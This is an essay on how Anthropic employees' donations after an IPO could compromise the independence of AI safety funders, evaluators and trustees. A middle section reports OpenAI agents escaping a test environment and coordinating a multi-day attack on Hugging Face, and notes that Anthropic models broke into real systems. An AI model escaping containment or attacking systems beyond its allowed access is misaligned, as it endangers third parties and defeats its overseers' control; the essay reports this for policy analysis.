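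Someone who tests models may also hope to work at a lab, which gives them a reason to soften their criticism of it. Anthropic has offered senior software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000, before any shares (Fore, 2026, *Anthropic’s potential $2 trillion IPO could turn staff into millionaires*). But reviewers need to know how labs train their models, and people with friends or former colleagues at the labs are more likely to know.

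A group's own interest in the share price probably matters less than its donors' goodwill. A group that spends $10 million a year might receive $4 million of that in Anthropic shares from staff. If its report caused the share price to fall by 10%, the same shares would bring in $0.4 million less, or 4% of the budget. If the report offended the donors, the group could lose the whole $4 million. Few nonprofit reports would move the share price of a company worth more than a trillion dollars anyway.

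Anthropic's safety policy says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company, but that wording may not cover the larger risk that reviewers depend on money from its staff. If "financial interest" only means owning stock, a group that gets 40% of its budget from Anthropic's staff could still pass the test.

In *EA as a Moloch nobody chose*, another forum writer worries that an AI company's staff could become the main funders of the groups meant to oversee the company. This could happen without anyone intending it, because employees who each give to a group they sincerely admire could together leave the field dependent on one company's workforce.

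### What happened in medicine and computer science?

Medical researchers have studied for decades how sponsorship relates to research results. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017) combined findings from 75 papers that compared manufacturers' studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The table gives the main results of this review for Cochrane, a network that reviews medical evidence.

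| How manufacturers' studies compared with others | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results on effectiveness favoured the product | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favoured the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favoured the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agreed with the study's own results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |
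| Low risk of bias from blinding | 1.25 | 1.05 to 1.50 | 13 |

A risk ratio of 1.27 means that if 50 out of 100 independent studies found that a drug worked, about 64 out of 100 sponsored studies would. If 50 of the independent studies reached conclusions that favoured the manufacturer, about 67 of the sponsored ones would. If the conclusions matched the results in 90 of the independent studies, they would match in only about 75 of the sponsored ones. The four papers on harms are too few to show a difference either way.

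Lundh and colleagues found that sponsored studies did as well as others on the usual checks of how researchers assigned patients to treatments, followed them up and reported outcomes, and did better at hiding from patients and doctors who got which treatment. They concluded that the standard checks cannot explain the industry bias. Sponsors can tilt a result without breaking any rule of method, for example by comparing a new drug with a weak rival or with too low a dose of a good one.

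A safety test could have the same flaw. An evaluator might run a sound test of whether a model helps beginners make a weapon when the more worrying question was whether it would deceive its developers, and a reviewer who checked only the methods would miss the problem.

The medical numbers shouldn't be applied directly to AI safety. Lundh and colleagues rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for effectiveness and low for conclusions. Manufacturers may also pay mainly for trials of drugs they already expect to work, which would explain part of the gap. A drug company often designs its own trial and holds the data, while an Anthropic engineer who gives to a research group usually does neither. The closest match in AI is a lab that pays for a test of its own model.

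*The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla, compares large technology companies with the tobacco industry and examines the funding of AI faculty at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the faculty whose funding the Abdallas could trace, more than half had received money from large technology companies. This shows how common the ties are, but not whether they changed anyone's findings.

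The Abdallas argue that funding helps a company look responsible, influence universities' events and decisions, shape research questions, and find academics who already agree with it. Finding sympathetic academics may matter most for AI safety. In 1954 American tobacco companies set up a research body that paid for real science, much of it about causes of disease other than smoking. The scientists did not have to lie, because the money let them do more of the work that already interested them. If donors whose wealth comes from Anthropic shares fund people who sincerely prefer technical fixes to a pause in AI development, that view could become more common in the field without anyone changing their mind.

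### Did Redwood's funding affect its work on the OpenAI breach?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI asked METR for an outside analysis. On 26 August, OpenAI published its own 37-page report, and METR and Redwood Research published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

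Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR did the investigation with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood, who was working as a METR contractor. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Their account was unflattering to OpenAI, describing agents that had coordinated an attack lasting several days on a message board the company had not approved.

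Smith reported that Redwood gets much of its money from Coefficient Giving, including a $36 million grant in November 2025. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, told him that this kind of organisation "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support". If Coefficient disliked a report, it could end Redwood's main source of income, which no other funder could easily replace.

But Coefficient had little reason to protect OpenAI, because Moskovitz and Tuna own no part of the company. Their nonprofit holds Anthropic shares, so any bias from Redwood's funding would have made the report harsher on OpenAI, whose customers might switch to Anthropic. Such a bias is hard to see in what METR published, and Anthropic could hardly claim a better record, having disclosed on 30 July that its own models had broken into real computer systems.

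OpenAI's influence came from its control over access. METR stated that, apart from the redactions it noted, OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions. A reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* still criticised OpenAI for demanding "extremely restrictive terms" and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The reader wanted investigators to have the same kind of access as the National Transportation Safety Board gets after an American plane crash, and laws to compel companies that refuse.

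METR has since said what a thorough investigation would need, as reported in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*:

- The ability to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour.
- Complete transcripts, or the environments needed to reconstruct what happened.
- Interviews with staff.
- Searches of the training data, to see how often similar incidents happened during training.

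In the most thorough investigations, researchers would also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour changed. Nobody could do all this in six days, and no donor could buy it without OpenAI's consent.

The case also shows how small the field is. Cotra used to make AI safety grants at Coefficient Giving, which funds Redwood. By November, METR listed Greenblatt among its staff.

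A review of Anthropic would be a harder test of the funders' influence. Anthropic (2026) says it plans to work with METR on an independent review of its July incidents. METR refuses gifts from lab staff, but its supporters include the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Schmidt Sciences, whose founders both invested in Anthropic in 2021. If someone from Redwood joined that review, the reviewers' financial ties would favour the company under investigation.

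### Did a trustee's other job create a conflict?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of Anthropic's board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. Zachary Robinson was a trustee from the Trust's beginning in 2023 until January 2026. *Zach Robinson will be CEA's next CEO* announced his appointment to run the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which organises the effective altruism movement's main conferences. He held both positions until he left the Trust.

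Robinson owned no Anthropic shares, but many of CEA's potential donors did. Staff pledges and the company match are worth about $66 billion at the IPO price, so a charity that received 1% would get about $660 million. A trustee in his position could therefore help his employer by choosing directors who put growth ahead of caution. There is no public evidence that Robinson did this. Anthropic said that his term had ended and did not mention a conflict of interest.

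Other trustees had similar ties. *Anthropic is not being consistently candid about their* describes Kanika Bahl, who left the Trust at the same time, as the head of Evidence Action, a charity that GiveWell has long funded. The Trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, used to be a managing director at GiveWell and runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. Anthropic's staff are likely to send some of their global health donations to GiveWell.

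Choosing trustees from outside effective altruism doesn't remove the problem, because think tanks and universities could also want grants from Anthropic's donors. Richard Fontaine runs the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, as Anthropic noted when he joined. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who replaced the two departing trustees, planned to move from the Carnegie Endowment to Stanford in July 2026. Almost anyone with enough experience to be a trustee will have worked for an institution that could use the money.

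The harm a biased trustee could do depends on how much power the Trust has. Before Anthropic published the details, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* argued that stockholders could apparently overrule or change the Trust. Anthropic's S-1 partly supports this, since the founders and staff together seem able to overrule the Trust. That would limit both the harm a trustee with a conflict of interest could do and the good an impartial one could do.

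Shah's role in the Public Benefit Fund may matter more. He and three co-founders reportedly oversee the fund, and global health is an obvious cause for it to support. Anthropic still has to publish the fund's rules, which could require anyone who runs a charity to withdraw from decisions about grants to that charity.

### Do pledged shares still bias staff?

An Anthropic employee who has pledged half of their shares argued in a forum discussion that a pledge does little to reduce an employee's bias, even though the employee can't spend the pledged shares on themselves. The value of the donation still depends on Anthropic's success. Colleagues would also give far more money to similar causes, so an employee who gave up their shares would still have nearly the same reasons to want the company to do well.

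If Anthropic's share price rose 10% from the IPO price, staff pledges and the match would together gain about $6.6 billion, which supports the employee's argument. An employee who cared about the charities receiving that money would have a reason to want the price to rise even if she owned no shares.

The employee did not think the shares affected their judgment much. They said they had argued inside Anthropic for things that would cost it money without thinking about their wealth, and that friends, status and living in Berkeley or San Francisco probably distorted people's views much more. Another forum user replied that people often don't notice what influences them. The employee accepted that outsiders had no reason to take their word for it.

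The employee also called the pledge legally binding, which is some evidence that staff cannot back out. Public accounts of the scheme leave this unclear.

Some people have criticised a lab at the risk of losing their own money. Tech Oversight (2025) described an investigation that drew on more than 200 sources, including dozens of former OpenAI employees. The former employees described restrictive non-disclosure agreements and threats to their vested equity. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, although he expected this to cost him equity worth about 85% of his family's wealth. After press reports about the agreements, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's vested equity.

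Cases like Kokotajlo's show that some people speak out even when it could cost them money, but not how many others signed and kept quiet. They also suggest an advantage of giving early, because an employer can't threaten to take back shares that an employee has already given to charity.

One argument for keeping some shares is that colleagues may find a warning more convincing from someone who would lose money if it proved right. A commenter in the forum discussion thought this worked mainly inside the company. Outsiders often can't tell what is in a lab's interest, and many already suspect that talk of dangerous AI is a way of selling it.

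Anthropic's leaders seem to worry about the incentives too. Fore, citing Axios, reported that interviewers ask job candidates how they would feel if Anthropic gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and its stock fell to zero. One candidate wrote on Blind, an anonymous workplace site, that they had answered honestly that they would not be happy.

The question is a weak test. Candidates know which answer the interviewer wants, and some reportedly spend more than $4,000 on interview coaching. The question may still discourage a few people who care only about money, and new staff learn from it that the company might one day make that choice. But an employee who answered sincerely before the listing could feel differently once she owned shares worth $10 million.

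### Which safeguards help?

Each safeguard deals with only part of the problem.

| Safeguard | What it reduces | What it leaves | Who uses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selling the shares | Interest in the share price | Loyalty, and hope of further gifts | Wellcome Trust; many donor-advised funds |
| Blind trust | The owner's knowledge of what she holds | Her knowledge of what she put in | No large safety funder has announced one |
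| Pooled fund | A donor's power over one grantee | Her power to leave the fund | Longview Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving |
| Disclosure | Hidden conflicts | The conflicts themselves | Epoch AI, METR, Transformer |
| Recusal | A conflicted person's part in a decision | Colleagues' loyalty to that person | Transformer; Christiano in his government job |
| Cap on one source | Dependence on one donor | Dependence on several donors who act alike | METR, under an earlier policy |
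| Refusing the money | Donors' direct influence | The lab's control of access | METR, Tarbell, Astralis Foundation |

Selling shares works best for a foundation, because it ends the foundation's interest in the share price. The Wellcome Trust sold its last shares in its drug company in 1995. Selling does less to make a grantee independent, because the grantee may still hope for another gift from donors whose wealth remains in the lab.

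In a blind trust, an independent manager looks after someone's investments without telling the owner what they are. This works well for a politician with a mixture of shares. But an Anthropic founder who put only Anthropic shares into one would know what it held until the manager sold them, and a large sale might become public. Moskovitz and Tuna no longer gain personally from the shares they transferred, but the transfer wasn't a blind trust, since it is public knowledge which shares they moved.

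Pooled funds put a grantmaker between donors and the groups they support. If an Anthropic engineer gives to one of Longview's funds and dislikes a report by a group the fund supports, she can stop giving to the fund but can't cut that group's funding directly. The fund's managers might still avoid grants that would upset many of their donors.

METR's rules show how hard it is to define which money comes from lab employees. It won't accept donations "made by or at the direction of" frontier lab employees. That covers a grant made from a donor-advised fund on an employee's advice, even though the money legally belongs to the charity that hosts the account. METR does accept money from pooled funds, including Longview's. If an employee gave to such a fund and its managers independently chose METR, the wording might allow the grant.

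Disclosure lets readers judge a report for themselves, but it sometimes comes late. Transformer disclosed in its article about Anthropic's donors that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, but added a disclosure about Longview only after publication. Epoch did not reveal OpenAI's role in FrontierMath until December 2024, when OpenAI announced a record score on the benchmark. Some of the mathematicians who had written problems for it had not known of OpenAI's role. Epoch now publishes a list of its clients. METR says that, in its reports on companies, it discloses any conflicts it can't remove.

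Recusal means someone with a conflict of interest stays out of a decision. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* bars a reporter whose spouse works for an AI company from directly covering that company. Christiano recuses himself from OpenAI matters in his government job. A newsroom can hand a story to another reporter, but a small testing group might lose its best experts for an Anthropic review if everyone with a close friend at the company had to stay out.

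Caps on donations need to count related donors together. Suppose a group with a $10 million budget accepts no more than 20% from any one donor. Eight Anthropic employees could each give $1 million without breaking the rule, and the group would get 80% of its money from one company's staff. METR's earlier policy, as its founder Elizabeth Barnes describes it in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, allowed gifts from lab employees other than senior decision-makers but kept their combined total below half of METR's funding. METR could still have lost nearly half of its budget if those donors had all stopped giving at the same time.

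Refusing money from lab wealth gives groups the strongest protection from donor influence, and METR now does this. Tarbell, which publishes Transformer, also rejects gifts from both frontier labs and their staff. The Center for AI Safety, FAR AI and MIRI had no published policy on such gifts in March 2026, according to Transformer.

Refusing the money makes hiring harder for METR, which competes with the labs for researchers. Barnes wrote that a shortage of funds limited its hiring to some degree. Refusing also doesn't make METR fully independent of the labs, which give it "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models. If each of its about 25 technical staff used $1 million of computing a year, a company could save METR $25 million a year. In *Who Funds the Watchdogs*, a commentator made a similar point about METR's tests of unreleased models, which it can run only because the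 labs choose to allow them.

Funders could reduce the cost by dividing the work. Donors with little or no lab stock could pay for the groups that judge labs, and lab staff could pay for training, alignment research and other work that does not involve judging their employer. Testing groups are fairly cheap. METR lists 32 technical and operations staff by name, who would cost about $32 million a year at $1 million each. That is roughly 2% of what funders other than the OpenAI Foundation expect to give in 2026. Coefficient Giving could easily pay that alone, but METR would then depend on one funder instead of the dozen or more that support it now.

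## Who would decide what gets funded?

The managers of a few pooled funds and advisory groups would probably decide where most of the safety money from Anthropic's staff goes, because few staff want to judge grants themselves. The founders are rich enough to set up their own grantmakers.

Coefficient Giving now directs most AI safety funding. It expects to supply about $1 billion, or a little over 60%, of the $1.6 billion that funders other than the OpenAI Foundation plan to give in 2026. If Anthropic's founders and staff added $1.8 billion a year and Coefficient directed none of it, its share would fall to about 30%. If donors sent half of the new money through Coefficient, it would still direct about 56% of the total.

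Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, said in July that he did not expect it "to play an overwhelmingly dominant role", KSL reported. But his annual letter set a goal of preparing for even larger growth in 2027 and 2028.

### Which routes could the money take?

The amounts in the table are the organisations' own figures, from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* and Manifund's July bulletin.

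| Route | Who picks the grantee | Recent amount |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Its staff, within a cause the donor chooses | Over $200m in 2025 from donors other than Good Ventures, for all causes |
| Longview's Frontier AI Fund | Longview's staff | $20m raised and $11.1m granted, December 2024 to September 2025 |
| Founders Pledge's catastrophic risks fund | The fund's staff | Over $1m for frontier AI projects in the first half of 2026 |
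| Manifund | Regrantors, people who each get a budget to give away | $6m in 234 grants in 2025 |
| Donor-advised fund, such as one at Daffy | The donor | Not public |
| Direct gift of shares | The donor | Not public |

Coefficient's separate funds let donors fund AI safety without funding animal welfare. The first grants from Longview's AI fund went to 18 organisations, including some that do communications and advocacy. Advisers can grow quickly when rich clients arrive. *Preparing for a Flush Future* (2026) quotes Founders Pledge as saying that it moved more money in the first two weeks of 2025 than in its first six years.

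A single gift can use two of these routes. An Anthropic engineer might put her shares into a Daffy account, and Anthropic would add its match. After Daffy sells the shares, she could recommend a grant to Longview's fund. Longview's staff would then choose a research group, so she would have picked the cause and the manager without reading any proposals.

Many Anthropic employees seem to want someone else to decide. *Incoming money, integrity, and collective action problems* (2026), an EA Forum post, reports that most of the employees its author has spoken to would rather find a fund manager they trust than compare charities. They work long hours, and some have found fundraising pitches stressful. The author works at Senterra Funders, which recommends animal welfare funds to these donors.

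A few employees also wanted advice on how to divide their giving between causes, so the author has been urging advisers to publish default splits. Staff pledges and the company match are worth about $66 billion at the IPO price, so if everyone followed one recommended split, raising AI safety's portion by ten percentage points would give it about $6.6 billion more.

### Why is it a problem if every charity asks?

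Each group gains an edge by pitching Anthropic's staff directly, but if hundreds of groups do it, they all pay for fundraisers and the staff stop listening. If 200 groups each hired a fundraiser for $150,000 a year, and the staff gave the same total they would have given anyway, the groups together would be $30 million a year worse off. A group that stops on its own saves $150,000 a year but may lose a gift worth millions.

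Employees at frontier labs told Jack Lewars, who runs the advisory firm Ultra Philanthropy, that they each already get up to 20 unsolicited emails a week from charities and wealth managers. They suspect that senders are harvesting their addresses or working them out (Lewars, 2026, *How (not) to fundraise from Anthropic staff*).

The Senterra author also worries about dishonest fundraising. Groups sometimes describe a project in terms of whatever the donor cares about, or ask for advice when they want money. Since Anthropic's staff may give for many years, one group's dishonesty this year could cost other groups money later.

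The two posts propose similar norms:

- Apply to a fund instead of pitching individual employees.
- If you do pitch someone, tell them so beforehand and make it easy to refuse.
- Describe the project's real goals and limits.
- Earn good ratings from evaluators that donors already trust, such as Coefficient and Longview.
- Write a costed plan for growth, including managers and financial staff.

Both authors work for intermediaries that would gain if charities followed this advice, and both acknowledge the conflict. One commenter on Lewars's post, who has raised money from donors she approached cold, read it as telling charities to prove themselves to "the existing gatekeepers". Lewars conceded that his approach doesn't help groups without connections. A commenter on the Senterra post objected that funds lobby the staff too, so the norm only replaces competition among charities with competition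 among funds. Its author replied that there are far fewer funds than charities.

Lewars claims that unsolicited emails almost never work, even for the sender. If so, charities should learn to stop sending them without a norm against them. Another reader offered to bet that the emails do raise more money, but thought the community might still be right to shun them. If the emails do raise more money, the norm is more useful but also harder to keep, because charities that break it gain at the expense of those that follow it.

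### Why can't money promised to charity pay for elections?

Most American charities come under section 501(c)(3) of the tax code. Donors can deduct their gifts, and in return the law forbids these charities to support or oppose any candidate. The ban also covers foundations and the charities that host donor-advised funds, so an employee who has put shares into a donor-advised fund can't use them to support or oppose a candidate.

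A charity can do some lobbying, meaning it can try to influence particular laws. Under a test that many charities choose, the limit is 20% of the first $500,000 they spend in a year, with lower rates above that and a ceiling of $1 million. A group that spends $10 million could use up to $650,000 for lobbying, and one that spends $35 million could use $1 million, less than 3% of its budget. Impartial research on AI policy generally doesn't count towards the limit.

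Advocacy groups under section 501(c)(4) can lobby as much as they like and do some election work, but donors can't deduct gifts to them. *We need unhobbled donors* (2026), by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, reports that most AI safety money comes from tax-deductible gifts and that few donors or large funders will give to 501(c)(4) groups.

Anthropic's match makes the difference much larger. With the match, an early employee's $83 share brings a charity $332. If she gives the share to an advocacy group instead, the group gets $83 and she gets no deduction. This assumes that the match covers only charities, as Anthropic's descriptions suggest. Even ignoring the deduction, she would have to think the advocacy group's work four times as valuable per dollar to justify giving there.

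Political donors therefore mostly use money they have not promised to charity. The law caps direct gifts at $7,000 per donor to each candidate across the primary and general elections, so the number of donors matters more than their wealth. Donors can give unlimited amounts to super PACs, but these may not coordinate their spending with a candidate. Dario Amodei gave $1 million to a super PAC that supports AI safeguards, according to Baeza Garcia (2026) in *Anthropic CEO donates $1 million to AI regulation advocate super PAC*.

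The founders' unpledged shares, a fifth of their holdings, were worth about $28 billion at the IPO price, so the limits on charities would hardly restrain a founder who wanted to spend heavily on politics.

### How do the company's political gifts differ?

Anthropic's political gifts come from the company's own funds, so charity law does not restrict them. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that it was giving another $20 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, after giving $20 million in February. Anthropic itself set the condition that the group could use the money for public education and policy work but not to influence the election of any candidate.

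Anthropic's condition on its $40 million matters because Transformer describes Public First Action as a group that backs candidates. Public First, the political network linked to the group, spent more than $63 million on the November 2026 elections, and 10 of its 17 congressional candidates won, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. If the network followed Anthropic's condition, all of that $63 million came from other donors. But Anthropic's money could still have helped indirectly, by paying for work that those donors would otherwise have had to fund.

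Lab wealth also funded an opposing network, Leading the Future, which wants lighter regulation. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, gave it $25 million, then dropped plans to give the same again after many OpenAI employees objected. The network spent at least $54 million, and 41 of its 48 candidates won seats in Congress. That is a better record than Public First's, but many of its candidates ran for safe seats.

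The two networks took opposite sides in a Democratic primary for Congress. Public First spent $15 million supporting Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI safety law, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him. Bores lost, and NDTV Profit credits his defeat with mobilising supporters of AI safety.

### Which work would gain, and which would lose?

Technical research would probably gain most. Lab staff understand it, it qualifies for the tax deduction and the company match, and a fund manager can easily defend it to donors who work in the industry. Policy research also qualifies, but fewer engineers can judge it. Lobbying would get less than its supporters think it deserves, even from staff who favour it, because a gift to an advocacy group brings in much less money without the deduction and match.

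Work that calls for a halt to advanced AI would probably get the least funding. A commenter on *Possible Anthropic billionaires* who favours a global ban on superintelligence argued that Anthropic's staff would tend to disagree, because people who want a ban mostly don't take jobs at an AI company, and those who do hear their colleagues' arguments every day. Neither reason depends on staff wanting to protect the value of their shares, so a donor who had sold all of theirs could still disagree with a ban.

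Pooled funds may add to the tilt, because their managers worry about their reputations. *A qualitative case for LTFF filling critical ecosystem gaps*, an appeal for donations to the Long-Term Future Fund, argues that many funders are too sensitive about publicity to pay for controversial projects. *We need unhobbled donors* predicts that large funders will keep neglecting public movements and groups that speak for workers or religious communities, and that the OpenAI Foundation will quietly avoid work that could hurt OpenAI's position.

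These groups would not necessarily lose any of their current funding. Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund, for example, could keep supporting the policies it favours, such as speed limits on AI development. But its grants would be a smaller share of the field's larger total funding, and the groups could find it harder to hire if better-funded technical groups raised salaries.

Existing funders could also offset the tilt. If Anthropic's staff paid for most interpretability research, Tallinn and Coefficient could move money to work those staff avoid funding. Tallinn seems more likely to do this, because Good Ventures already turns down some policy grants that Coefficient's staff recommend.

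### Would more donors mean more variety?

Lewars (2026), in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big*, argues for having several large grantmakers. He has sat in strategy meetings where charities asked what Coefficient Giving would think of a plan. He argues that one grant officer's decision can settle whether a group survives, and that nobody can correct the dominant funder's mistakes. He also doubts that any large grantmaker can more than double its giving in a year, so money sent only to the biggest ones might have to wait to be granted. He discloses that he would benefit from a move to smaller advisers.

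Lewars also gives the main arguments against his view. New grantmakers might poach staff from existing ones or hire people with the same opinions, and two funders might unknowingly pay for the same work. Having more funders also makes it more likely that someone will back a harmful project, because only one of them has to misjudge it. Researchers call this the unilateralist's curse.

A simple formula shows both effects:

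chance that at least one funder backs a project = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Here p is the chance that any one funder says yes, and n is the number of funders. Suppose each funder has a 40% chance of backing a good but unusual project and a 10% chance of backing a harmful one by mistake.

| Funders who judge independently | Good project gets money | Harmful project gets money |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 10% |
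| 5 | 92% | 41% |
| 15 | over 99% | 79% |

Going from one funder to five achieves most of the gain for good projects. Adding ten more does little for good projects but nearly doubles the danger from harmful ones. This supports Lewars's preference for a handful of large funders. He thinks they could avoid most harmful grants by discussing them with each other, though these discussions might also lead them to reject good but unusual ones.

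The formula counts independent judgments, so fifteen donors who follow the same adviser count as one judgment. About 2,650 people seem to take part in Anthropic's match, but their views will matter little if most of their money goes through three or four funds. *We need unhobbled donors* criticizes pooled funds for averaging out the differences between donors. A commenter on the *Incoming money* post thought the AI safety funds already coordinate heavily, and that relying on funds would leave decisions to a few dozen people.

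That commenter admired the regranting programme at FTX's Future Fund, which let many people make grants on their own judgment. The Senterra author replied that most Anthropic staff have neither the time nor the expertise to build something similar. Another reader, who had nearly received a regrant from FTX, guessed that such programmes also waste a lot of money. Manifund runs a small regranting programme whose grants average about $26,000.

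Staff who don't want to judge grants can still add variety by dividing their money among funds that disagree. Lewars suggests that anyone with more than $100 million to give should consider starting a new fund with other donors. The founders could add much more variety by setting up separate foundations. If each put in $16 billion and each foundation paid out 5% a year, the seven new funders would each give about $800 million a year to all causes, or 40% of what Coefficient expects to give in 2026. But the seven founders built a company together and vote as a group to control it, so their foundations might often agree.
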